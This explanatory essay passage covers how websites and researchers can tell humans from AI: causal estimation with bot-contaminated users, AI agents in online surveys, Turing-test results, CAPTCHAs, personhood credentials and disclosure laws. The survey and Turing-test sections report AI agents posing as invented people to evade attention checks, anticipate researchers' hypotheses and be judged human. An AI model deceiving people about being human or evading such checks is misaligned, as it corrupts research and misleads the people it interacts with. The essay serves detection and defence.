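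Each user started one discussion thread. In every round, each user saw four threads, with popular ones more likely to appear, and could reply to, like or skip each. Engagement was the number of threads a user replied to or liked. For treated users, a success story replaced one of the four threads.

After four warm-up rounds, the researchers continued the simulation in three ways, each for 12 rounds. In one version nobody saw the stories, and in another everyone did. Comparing the human users in these two versions gives the true effect on humans, which no real site could observe. In the third version, the experiment, each user had a 20% chance of seeing a story in each of the first four rounds, 50% in the next four and 80% in the last four. The method had to recover the true effect from this version alone, without knowing which users were human. The researchers repeated everything ten times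 with new users.

### Recovering the human effect from group averages

The method starts with a probability that each account is human, perhaps estimated by a classifier from the account's past behaviour. Such classifiers are often unreliable about a single account, but here they only need to be right on average about large groups.

A simple case without interference shows how an analyst can find the effect on humans without identifying which participants are human. Suppose the stories raise engagement by 0.3 in a group that is 80% human and lower it by 0.3 in a group that is 20% human. The effect rises by 0.1 for every ten percentage points of humans, so it would be 0.5 in an entirely human group.

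To allow for interference, Overman and colleagues use this equation for the engagement of user i in round t:

Yᵢ(t) = δᵢ + τᵢWᵢ(t) + Σⱼ [Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ(t)] × [αWⱼ(t) + βYⱼ(t − 1) + γWⱼ(t)Yⱼ(t − 1)] + εᵢ(t)

- Wᵢ(t) is 1 if user i sees a story in that round and 0 otherwise.
- δᵢ is the user's baseline engagement and τᵢ is the direct effect of seeing a story. Each has one value for humans (δₕ, τₕ) and another for AIs (δₐ, τₐ).
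- Aᵢⱼ is user j's lasting influence on user i, and Bᵢⱼ(t) is the part of that influence that changes from round to round.
- The last pair of square brackets contains what user j passes on, which depends on whether j sees a story now and how engaged j was in the previous round.
- εᵢ(t) is chance variation.

Nobody can estimate a separate influence for every pair of users. The researchers assume that these influences are independent random draws from normal distributions and that each one is small. In a large population the individual influences then average out, and the average engagement of a group s is

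yₛ(t) = δₕqₛ + δₐ(1 − qₛ) + [τₕqₛ + τₐ(1 − qₛ)]pₛ(t) + k₁p(t) + k₂y(t − 1) + k₃p(t)y(t − 1).

Here qₛ is the group's average probability of being human and pₛ(t) is the share of the group that sees a story. The same letters without the s refer to the whole site. The unknown network now appears only in three numbers, k₁, k₂ and k₃, so there are seven numbers to estimate. The procedure is as follows:

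1. Sort the accounts into three bands by their probability of being human.
2. Within each band, form groups that differ in how many rounds of treatment their members had. This gives about nine groups. The analyst must not look at engagement while forming them.
3. For every group and round, calculate the average engagement and the share treated.
4. Find the seven numbers that fit these averages best.
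5. Use them to project engagement with everyone treated and with no one treated, setting qₛ to 1. The difference is the estimated effect on humans.

The AIs are still on the site in the last step and still influence everyone, so the result is the effect on people who share the site with AIs. The effect on people could be different on a site without AIs.

Overman and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of users grows, provided that the experiment meets two conditions. First, the groups must cover all four combinations of a low or high share of humans and a low or high treatment rate. Second, the site's treatment rate, its previous average engagement and the product of the two must vary separately enough over time for the analyst to distinguish their effects. They write that three rounds can be enough, but a fourth seems necessary because the analyst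 must also separate these effects from the constant baseline. The simulation had plenty of rounds.

### Why removing probable bots didn't help

The researchers tried three classifiers, which misclassified about 8%, 2% and 1% of accounts. They also tried simpler methods, including causal message passing, an existing technique that handles unknown networks but assumes only one type of user. The true effect on humans was 0.505.

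| Method | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| New method, 8% of accounts misjudged | 0.605 | 0.101 |
| New method, 2% misjudged | 0.475 | 0.037 |
| New method, 1% misjudged | 0.389 | 0.116 |
| Causal message passing | 0.022 | 0.483 |
| Treated minus untreated users | −0.022 | 0.527 |
| Treated minus untreated, probable humans only | −0.028 | 0.533 |

The last row shows almost no effect even though the probable bots were removed, and the remaining AIs can't be the main reason. AIs reacted negatively and humans positively, but even with the worst classifier, about 92% of the remaining users were human. A comparison that captured the full effect would therefore have given roughly 0.92 × 0.505 − 0.08 × 0.418 = 0.43.

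The comparison failed because the stories also affected the untreated humans. They read threads that treated users had already made more cheerful. Many had also seen a story in an earlier round, and the simulation carried each user's mood into the next round. Treated and untreated humans therefore behaved much alike in any given round, although both would have been less engaged without any stories.

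The group equation allows humans and AIs to differ only in their baselines and in the direct effect of seeing a story. The baselines cancel when the analyst subtracts one projection from the other, so the method can produce a large effect for humans and almost none for the whole site only if the direct effect for humans, τₕ, is much larger than the one for AIs, τₐ. Yet the comparison among probable humans found almost no direct effect. The fitted "direct effect" probably includes people's reaction to a livelier site, because treatment rates rose in every group as they rose across the site.

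The original equation lets humans and AIs react differently to other users, but the group equation gives every group the same reaction. That seems justified only if humans and AIs respond to others equally strongly on average. The total was about right in this simulation, but the method is worth testing with other treatment schedules and with types that respond differently to others.

Applying causal message passing to the probable humans alone would also have been useful, because it would have shown how much the new method gains over combining an existing way of handling interference with a good classifier.

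### How far the assumptions hold

The simulation tests the statistics but provides no evidence about how real people behave. Its instructions described the simulated humans as motivated by success stories and the AIs as finding positive posts naive, so the opposite reactions were built in. Real people and real bots might differ less, or in ways the equation leaves out.

The probabilities also have to be informative. If every account has a 50% chance of being human, every group has the same expected mix and there is no pattern to extend. They have to be calibrated too, meaning that about 80% of accounts with a score of 0.8 are human. The middle classifier in the simulation was not calibrated, because it gave humans scores of around 0.8 and AIs scores of around 0.2, and nearly all the accounts scoring around 0.8 were human.

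Classifier scores that are too cautious can exaggerate the estimated effect. Suppose a story raises engagement by 0.5 in an entirely human group that the classifier scores as 80% human, and lowers it by 0.5 in an entirely AI group that it scores as 20% human. Extending the line through these two points to 100% human gives an effect of 0.83 instead of 0.5. This may partly explain why the weakest classifier led to an overestimate. Overman and colleagues attribute the differences between the classifiers to a trade-off in which noisier scores create more varied groups but confuse humans with AI more often. Under either explanation, the good result with the middle classifier may depend partly on errors that happened to cancel.

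The people who look like bots may also be atypical, which is harder to notice. If heavy users post short, frequent messages, a classifier might give them low scores, and they might also care less about success stories. The method would then count a difference between heavy and light users as a difference between humans and bots. The site should also calculate the scores from behaviour recorded before the experiment, because the treatment could make people look more or less human.

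### Accounts that a person and an AI share

In the equation, every account is either human or AI and remains so. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a continuum, from people who use a language model to translate or polish an answer to people who have it do the whole task.

If a person and an AI take turns using an account, a treatment can change how often each of them acts. In an invented example, a woman replies to two threads in each round when she uses the site herself, and her AI replies to one in each of the other rounds. At first each handles half the rounds, so the account averages 1.5 replies per round. The treatment, a set of success stories, then interests her enough that she handles 80% of the rounds. The account's average rises by 0.3 to 1.8, although she and the AI each behave as before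 on their own turns. The replies she writes herself rise from 1 to 1.6 per round, which is twice as big an increase. Which increase counts as the effect on humans depends on whether the site's operators care about activity or about people taking part.

If a person edits an AI's drafts, the reply is a joint decision and may not resemble an average of what each would have written alone. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that mixtures of people and AI sometimes do better than either alone and sometimes worse. They conclude that researchers have to measure the results of different mixtures directly, because the separate results for people and AI don't predict them.

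An analyst could treat "person with AI help" as a third type, with its own baseline and direct effect. The analyst would then need groups that differ in their shares of both assisted people and AIs, and a classifier that can recognise assistance. According to Rilla and colleagues, occasional assistance is often hard to detect from the answers alone.

### Surveys with AI respondents

Survey respondents usually don't interact, so interference is less of a problem, but researchers still may not know which respondents are human. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that a coherent set of answers came from a person.

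A few false responses can change which candidate leads in a close poll. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point amounts to 16 people. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and calculated that adding 10 to 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. This assumes the responses get into the sample. He thinks polls that choose addresses or phone numbers at random are probably immune.

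AI respondents can also distort experiments within surveys. In one well-known design, researchers ask some people whether they would support a US strike on a democracy and ask others about a non-democracy. In an earlier study, support among human participants was 41% for striking a democracy and 50% for a non-democracy, a difference of 9 points. The agent's answers differed by 34 points (23% and 57%). It also correctly guessed what the researchers expected to find in more than 84% of trials. If 10% of a sample consisted of such agents, the measured difference would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points. AI respondents can therefore make a researcher's hypothesis look better supported than it is, whereas the same share of careless respondents answering at random would reduce the difference to 8.1 points. In a second experiment, about welfare, the exaggeration was much smaller, about 3 points.

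Westwood's study shows what an agent can do, but he says that nobody has a precise measure of how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he doesn't distinguish between people who get help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate unaided within a company's panel of regular respondents. An agent on a panel would have to build up a credible history and avoid checks across many surveys, which Westwood didn't test. The journal that published his study rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants. The distinction is still good, because each of the three cases requires different evidence.

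Two studies from 2026 tried to estimate how many study participants were AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 893 respondents on seven online platforms and to 211 people they met in person. They used five tests that people rarely fail. The share of respondents who failed at least one was 2.4% among those met in person, 6% on Prolific, 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms.

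The preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found far fewer. Among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, a detector flagged 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. The researchers concluded that differences in how carefully people answer are a bigger problem than AI agents.

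In a pilot, this detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. But Prolific developed the detector, funded the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, which may partly explain why it found fewer suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk.

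Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch people who paste in text or look up answers, so the two studies' results may differ less than they seem to. People who get help from AI are probably much more common than AI agents. In a small study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may not have been using AI.

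Surveys that anyone can join may be more vulnerable to AI-generated responses than panels are. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers launched in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

Researchers can also mistake people for AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes suspected bots that turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots in their own Prolific data accept a critic's demonstration that response-time patterns weren't enough to show that bots were present.

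### Estimating the AI share with an imperfect detector

The share of respondents that a detector flags is not the share of AIs, because detectors miss some AIs and flag some people. Let x be the true share of AIs, d the share of AIs that the detector catches, e the share of humans it wrongly flags, and f the share of all respondents it flags. The flagged respondents are the AIs it catches plus the humans it gets wrong:

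f = dx + e(1 − x).

Solving for x gives

x = (f − e) / (d − e).

Suppose a detector flags 20% of all respondents and wrongly flags 5% of humans. If it catches 70% of AIs, the AI share of respondents is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. If it catches only 30%, the share is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%. The flagged share alone therefore can't show whether most respondents are human. If the 5% is right, the AI share is at least 16%, the figure for a detector that catches every AI.

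The same calculation shows what would happen if the researcher removed everyone the detector flagged.

| Out of 1,000 respondents | Detector catches 70% of AIs | Detector catches 30% of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs | 231 | 600 |
| AIs flagged | 162 | 180 |
| Humans flagged | 38 | 20 |
| AIs among the 800 left | 69 | 420 |

AIs make up about 9% of the cleaned survey with the better detector and more than half with the worse one. The researcher removes the same number of respondents in both cases and may feel equally reassured.

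Zhang and colleagues' tests flagged 2.4% of the people who took them and every commercial agent working alone. If we therefore set d = 1, the formula gives an AI share of about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. But the tests flagged only 67% of the surveys that one agent, ChatGPT Atlas, completed with some human help. If the tests flagged AI respondents in general at that rate, the shares would be about 6% and 60%.

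The share of AI participants on Prolific could also be zero. The difference between 6% and 2.4% is not statistically significant in samples of this size, and people at home may paste or look things up more often than people with a researcher next to them. If 6% of humans on Prolific failed the tests for such reasons, they would account for all the failures without any AI participants.

The catch rate, d, is the hardest number to find because researchers can measure it only for agents they have, and other agents may be easier or harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all the tests, and the tests never caught it. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so anyone using it to make money would have lost money. That cost is less of a deterrent to someone who wants to change a poll's result. Tchernichovski and Jacoby also note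 that the cost of running AI agents has been falling fast.

A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct the average answer as well as the count, using the same extrapolation as in the dating experiment. Suppose the average rating on a scale from 0 to 5 is 2.5 among flagged respondents and 1.0 among the rest. With the detector that catches 70% of AIs, the flagged group is 81% AI and the other group is 9% AI. Extending the line through these two points to 0% AI gives a human average of about 0.8. This assumes that the AIs the detector misses answer like those it catches, and that the humans it flags answer like other humans.

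The second part of that assumption is doubtful for some questions. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. Some of those who failed may have been people who use AI for surveys, and they would find it more acceptable than other people.

With the detector that is supposed to catch 30% of AIs, the same correction to the invented ratings gives a human average of −1.1, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 0. Either the detector catches more than 30% of AIs, or the AIs it misses answer differently from those it catches. A wrong catch rate can also produce a possible average, so to check the rate, the researcher would need some respondents whose type she had verified in another way.

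## What disclosure and proof of personhood establish

A researcher who needs respondents of known type could ask them to prove that they are human, or rely on a rule that AI systems must identify themselves. How much this helps depends on what exactly the check establishes. In an invented example, a city asks its residents online whether to close a street to cars. A check on one of the responses might support any of four claims:

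- *Distinct holder:* a real person holds the account, and has no other account on the site.
- *Presence:* a person is at the other end now.
- *Authorisation:* a person gave permission for this response.
- *Choice:* a person decided what the response would be.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A person at a keyboard may be running forty accounts. A resident may authorise a response she hasn't read, or choose one and have a program send it the next day while she sleeps.

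The purpose determines which claim matters. A ticket seller who wants to stop bulk buying needs distinct holders and has little reason to care who clicks. A bank needs authorisation for a payment. The city wants to count residents' opinions, so it needs both distinct holders and choice. Choice is the hardest of the four claims to check.

### Conversation as a test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, that both try to convince the interrogator they are the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators messaged both witnesses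 on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human.

Some of the models had only brief instructions to seem human. Others also had to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. In a later experiment, another 205 online workers had to talk for a full 15 minutes.

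| AI witness | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators who guessed at random would have picked the machine as the human half the time. In the study, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona 73% of the time, which means that they could tell the witnesses apart but drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people write, and the persona fitted that idea better than many real people did. If so, the results could change quickly as people's expectations change.

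Local knowledge helped judges less than one might hope. The students could ask about slang and lunch spots on campus, but they still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to expose the model. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, their true accuracy could be from about a third to two-thirds, so the study shows only that being Finnish gave them no large advantage.

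A website usually has to judge one account at a time, without a known human beside it for comparison. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had interrogators talk to a single witness for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. Suppose half the accounts on a site are AI systems that perform like GPT-4. A verdict of "human" then raises the probability that the account is a person from 50% to

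0.67 / (0.67 + 0.54) ≈ 55%.

A site that removed everyone who failed would lose a third of its real people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and then judged whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

Jones and Bergen suggest that practice with feedback, or payment for correct verdicts, might make interrogators better, but developers have released stronger models since these tests. Even a perfect interrogator could establish only that a human is present. That person could be relaying an AI system's messages word for word, or could convince the interrogator from ten accounts in turn.

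### CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A CAPTCHA automates the same idea. The website sets a task that people find easy and computers find hard, such as reading distorted letters or finding traffic lights in pictures. According to The Telegraph India, AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles, so websites rely more on background signals such as mouse movements, typing speed and device information. A visitor who seems human enough may never see a puzzle.

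A solved puzzle used to be reasonable evidence that a human was present, but it was never reasonable evidence of who held the account, because bot operators can pay strangers to solve puzzles for them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, put the price at a fraction of a cent.

Checks on behaviour also wrongly block more people as bots become better at imitating them. In an invented example, 9,000 people and 1,000 bots visit a site. At first, blocking 95% of the bots (950) also blocks 5% of the people (450). Later the bots behave more like people, and blocking 95% of them also blocks 30% of the people (2,700). About three-quarters of the blocked visitors are then human.

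### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing which person. It relies on two things that AI systems can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to forge well-designed cryptography. It works as follows:

1. The applicant gives an issuer some evidence that originated offline. This might be a passport, a tax number, an eye scan, or the word of people who already have credentials.
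2. The issuer checks that she hasn't already had a credential from it, gives her one to keep on her phone, and stores as little about her as possible.
3. When a website asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she has a valid credential that she hasn't yet used on this site.
4. The credential expires after a while, or the issuer checks again that she still holds it. This makes a stolen or sold credential less useful.

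The website can recognise her when she returns, but it can't find out who she is or follow her elsewhere. One standard way to achieve this is to keep a secret number k on the phone and calculate

pseudonym = F(k, name of the site),

where the results of F look random to anyone who doesn't know k. Her phone always produces the same pseudonym for the city's site, so the city can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. Her pseudonym on a dating site is completely different. The two sites and the issuer can't connect the pseudonyms even if they pool their records.

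Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives at most one credential per person. If the city accepts three issuers, a resident could open three accounts, so separate accounts would not prove that the holders are different people. But someone who wanted to send 9,000 false responses would still need credentials from at least 3,000 people, which is much harder than creating email addresses. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator's consultation on net neutrality.

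Similar systems already exist. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and the government of British Columbia issues a comparable credential. Adler and colleagues don't endorse any particular system or assess whether any existing one meets their requirements. Adler and Hitzig were at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that led Worldcoin's development. The paper discloses this connection.

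### A credential lent to an AI agent

Suppose a resident has a credential and also uses an AI agent. The city would receive the same valid proof in each of these cases:

| What happened | Distinct holder | Presence | Authorisation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She writes her own response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her agent writes a response, and she approves it unread | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
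| She tells her agent to answer all the city's surveys, and it answers this one overnight | Yes | No | In general terms | No |
| She sells her account, and the buyer's program responds | No | No | Only by the buyer | No |

Adler and colleagues expect people to make a business of handing verified accounts to AI systems if a site lets one credential verify unlimited accounts. They propose limiting the number of accounts per credential. Someone could still give an AI system a verified dating account and have it deceive people, but the system would have one false profile instead of thousands.

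That works well against scams and ticket buying, where the damage grows with the number of accounts. It helps the city less, because if 5,000 residents each use the same AI model to answer for them, the city will correctly count 5,000 distinct people, but the responses may mostly reflect one model's view of traffic policy.

Besides asking for a credential at sign-up, the city could require a new proof for every response, tie that proof to the exact wording, and have the resident unlock her phone with a fingerprint before sending it. These steps would provide evidence of presence and authorisation. They still wouldn't establish choice, because she can approve a response without reading it, just as an official can sign whatever a program recommends.

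A ban on AI agents can be hard to enforce. Adler and colleagues accept that a site may struggle to notice when a verified person hands her account to an agent after signing up. The site would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, which means judging behaviour again.

They also describe a more open arrangement, in which an agent identifies itself as an agent and proves that it acts for some credential holder. If the agent causes harm and its principal does nothing, the site can stop the principal from verifying agents. The site can also see when several agents have the same principal. For example, a buyer at an auction might send five agents with low offers so that the seller underestimates what an item is worth. The site could link the five without learning the buyer's name. However, a seller who wanted to sue would need the name, which the credential alone can't provide.

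### Identifiers for AI agents

Other proposals identify the AI system instead of the person. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggests giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up information about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the identifier could link to safety certificates or to the developer's description of the system. Investigators could use it after an incident, and a website could block one harmful agent without blocking the rest. But attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

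Unlike a personhood credential, an identifier doesn't limit how many identities one operator can have. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to AI agents because an operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost. It suggests, among other things, requiring a deposit for each agent. If the deposit were £100, an operator would have to tie up £100,000 to run 1,000 agents. This would discourage small-time cheats, but richer operators could still run more agents, so a vote among the agents would favour the rich.

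By spring 2026, parts of such a system were in place. *AI Identity* (2026), an April survey, reports that the company Indicio issues signed credentials directly to agents. In March, an industry foundation took over a specification for identifying agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools. Another scheme, TRAIL, was still a draft. None of these can show whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or whether someone has manipulated it.

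Arbel and colleagues point out that there is also no public registry for checking such credentials. A bank can look up an unfamiliar company in a state register and phone its managers, but it has no comparable place to check a credential presented by an unfamiliar agent.

An identifier could support authorisation if it came with a signed statement of what the principal allows the agent to do. The bank could then see that the agent may make payments of up to £500, but it wouldn't know whether the principal had considered this payment.

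### Duties to disclose

The law can also require those who provide or use AI systems to disclose that a machine is involved. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it. This second duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

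If a shop assistant pastes a chatbot's replies into her messages to a customer, the chatbot interacts directly only with her. She knows what it is, so the first duty doesn't seem to help the customer. The exception to the second duty depends on whether a person reviewed the text and took responsibility for it. That test is closer to authorisation than to choice.

A California law from July 2019 is narrower. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), a proposal from Stanford researchers, describes it as the first US state law against using bots to mislead people online in order to sell something or influence a vote. As passed, the law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". A human assistant who reads every reply before pasting it probably isn't running a bot under this definition.

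The Stanford group would go further and require any AI agent that works autonomously to produce, on demand, a cryptographic token that identifies it as artificial and names the product. If the agent learns from experience, the token would also include a fingerprint of its ownership and training history. The group leaves open whether the requirement should cover staff who give chatbots brief suggestions to turn into polished prose.

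All three rules mainly concern whether someone is in contact with a machine. The customer in the shop is in contact with a person, so the rules are weakest in cases like this, where a person passes on what a machine wrote.

A lack of disclosure is also poor evidence that someone is human. If 600 people and 400 AI systems phone a company and 90% of the AI systems identify themselves, the other 40 make up about 6% of the remaining callers. If only half identify themselves, the share is 25%. AI callers that intend to deceive are the least likely to identify themselves.

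Personhood credentials have the opposite weakness, because a caller without one may be a machine or a person who never enrolled. Adler and colleagues suggest that a lack of proof could become informative even if proof is voluntary, because agents whose principals are trustworthy would want to prove this, and people would become suspicious of the rest. This works only if honest people can easily get the proof. An honest person without a passport, for example, may be unable to get it.

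### People who pose as AI

Checks that look only for machines posing as people miss people posing as machines. In early 2026, some observers of Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, suspected that people were behind some of its most striking posts. The Stanford group had already wondered whether human callers might pretend to be bots to avoid blame. For example, a debt collector who threatens a customer might prefer her to think a faulty program did it.

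A personhood credential can't prevent a person from posing as an AI system, because she can choose not to show it. An agent identifier doesn't rule this out either. A valid signature shows that the sender has the agent's secret key, and a person with the key can sign a message she typed herself.

A stronger check would have the company that runs a model sign each of the model's outputs. Readers would then know that the model had produced the words, but the person instructing it might have dictated them. Readers of a dictated post could mistake the person's choice for the model's. The reverse happens when the resident approves her agent's response unread, because the agent's choice then appears to be hers. Anyone who uses such posts as evidence of what AI systems do on their own therefore also needs to see the instructions.

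### Objections to personhood credentials

Many people would worry that a credential could link what they write online to their name. The cryptography prevents the issuer and the websites from doing this through the credential, even if they cooperate. But websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask for a photo of a passport, claiming to need it to renew the credential. Most users also can't check the cryptography themselves, so someone who criticises her government may distrust the system and stay silent even if it works perfectly.

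Credentials could also exclude people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use other evidence, such as fingerprints, and that websites can reserve credentials for optional features. They add that credentials might help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity. This is plausible if enrolment is easy, but an optional credential may become necessary in practice if readers start to ignore unverified comments. People without credentials could still post, but they would lose much of their audience.

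Issuers would also have considerable power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, public software code and a choice of issuers, so that someone refused by one issuer could try another. But each additional issuer the city accepts lets every resident open another account, so the city has to balance protection against a bad issuer with protection against duplicate responses.

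Credentials would help some of the people current checks wrongly reject. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now uses an AI tool to speak in his own voice. Companies that screen out AI callers keep flagging him because his voice is AI-generated, even though a human is calling. A credential would let him prove that he is a person however he sounds.

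Enrolment can also go wrong, especially if it relies on body scans. To prevent duplicates, the issuer has to compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. Suppose a scan wrongly matches two different people once in 100 million comparisons. With 6 million people enrolled, a new applicant has about a 6% chance of matching someone else, and the issuer may refuse her because she seems to have a credential already. With 600 million enrolled, almost every new applicant would match somebody. The issuer could require a closer match, but it would then miss more people who were enrolling twice.

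Lost phones create a similar problem. If the issuer replaces credentials readily, some people will falsely report a lost phone to get a second credential. If the issuer is strict, a person who has really lost her phone may be unable to prove that she is human until the issuer accepts her explanation.
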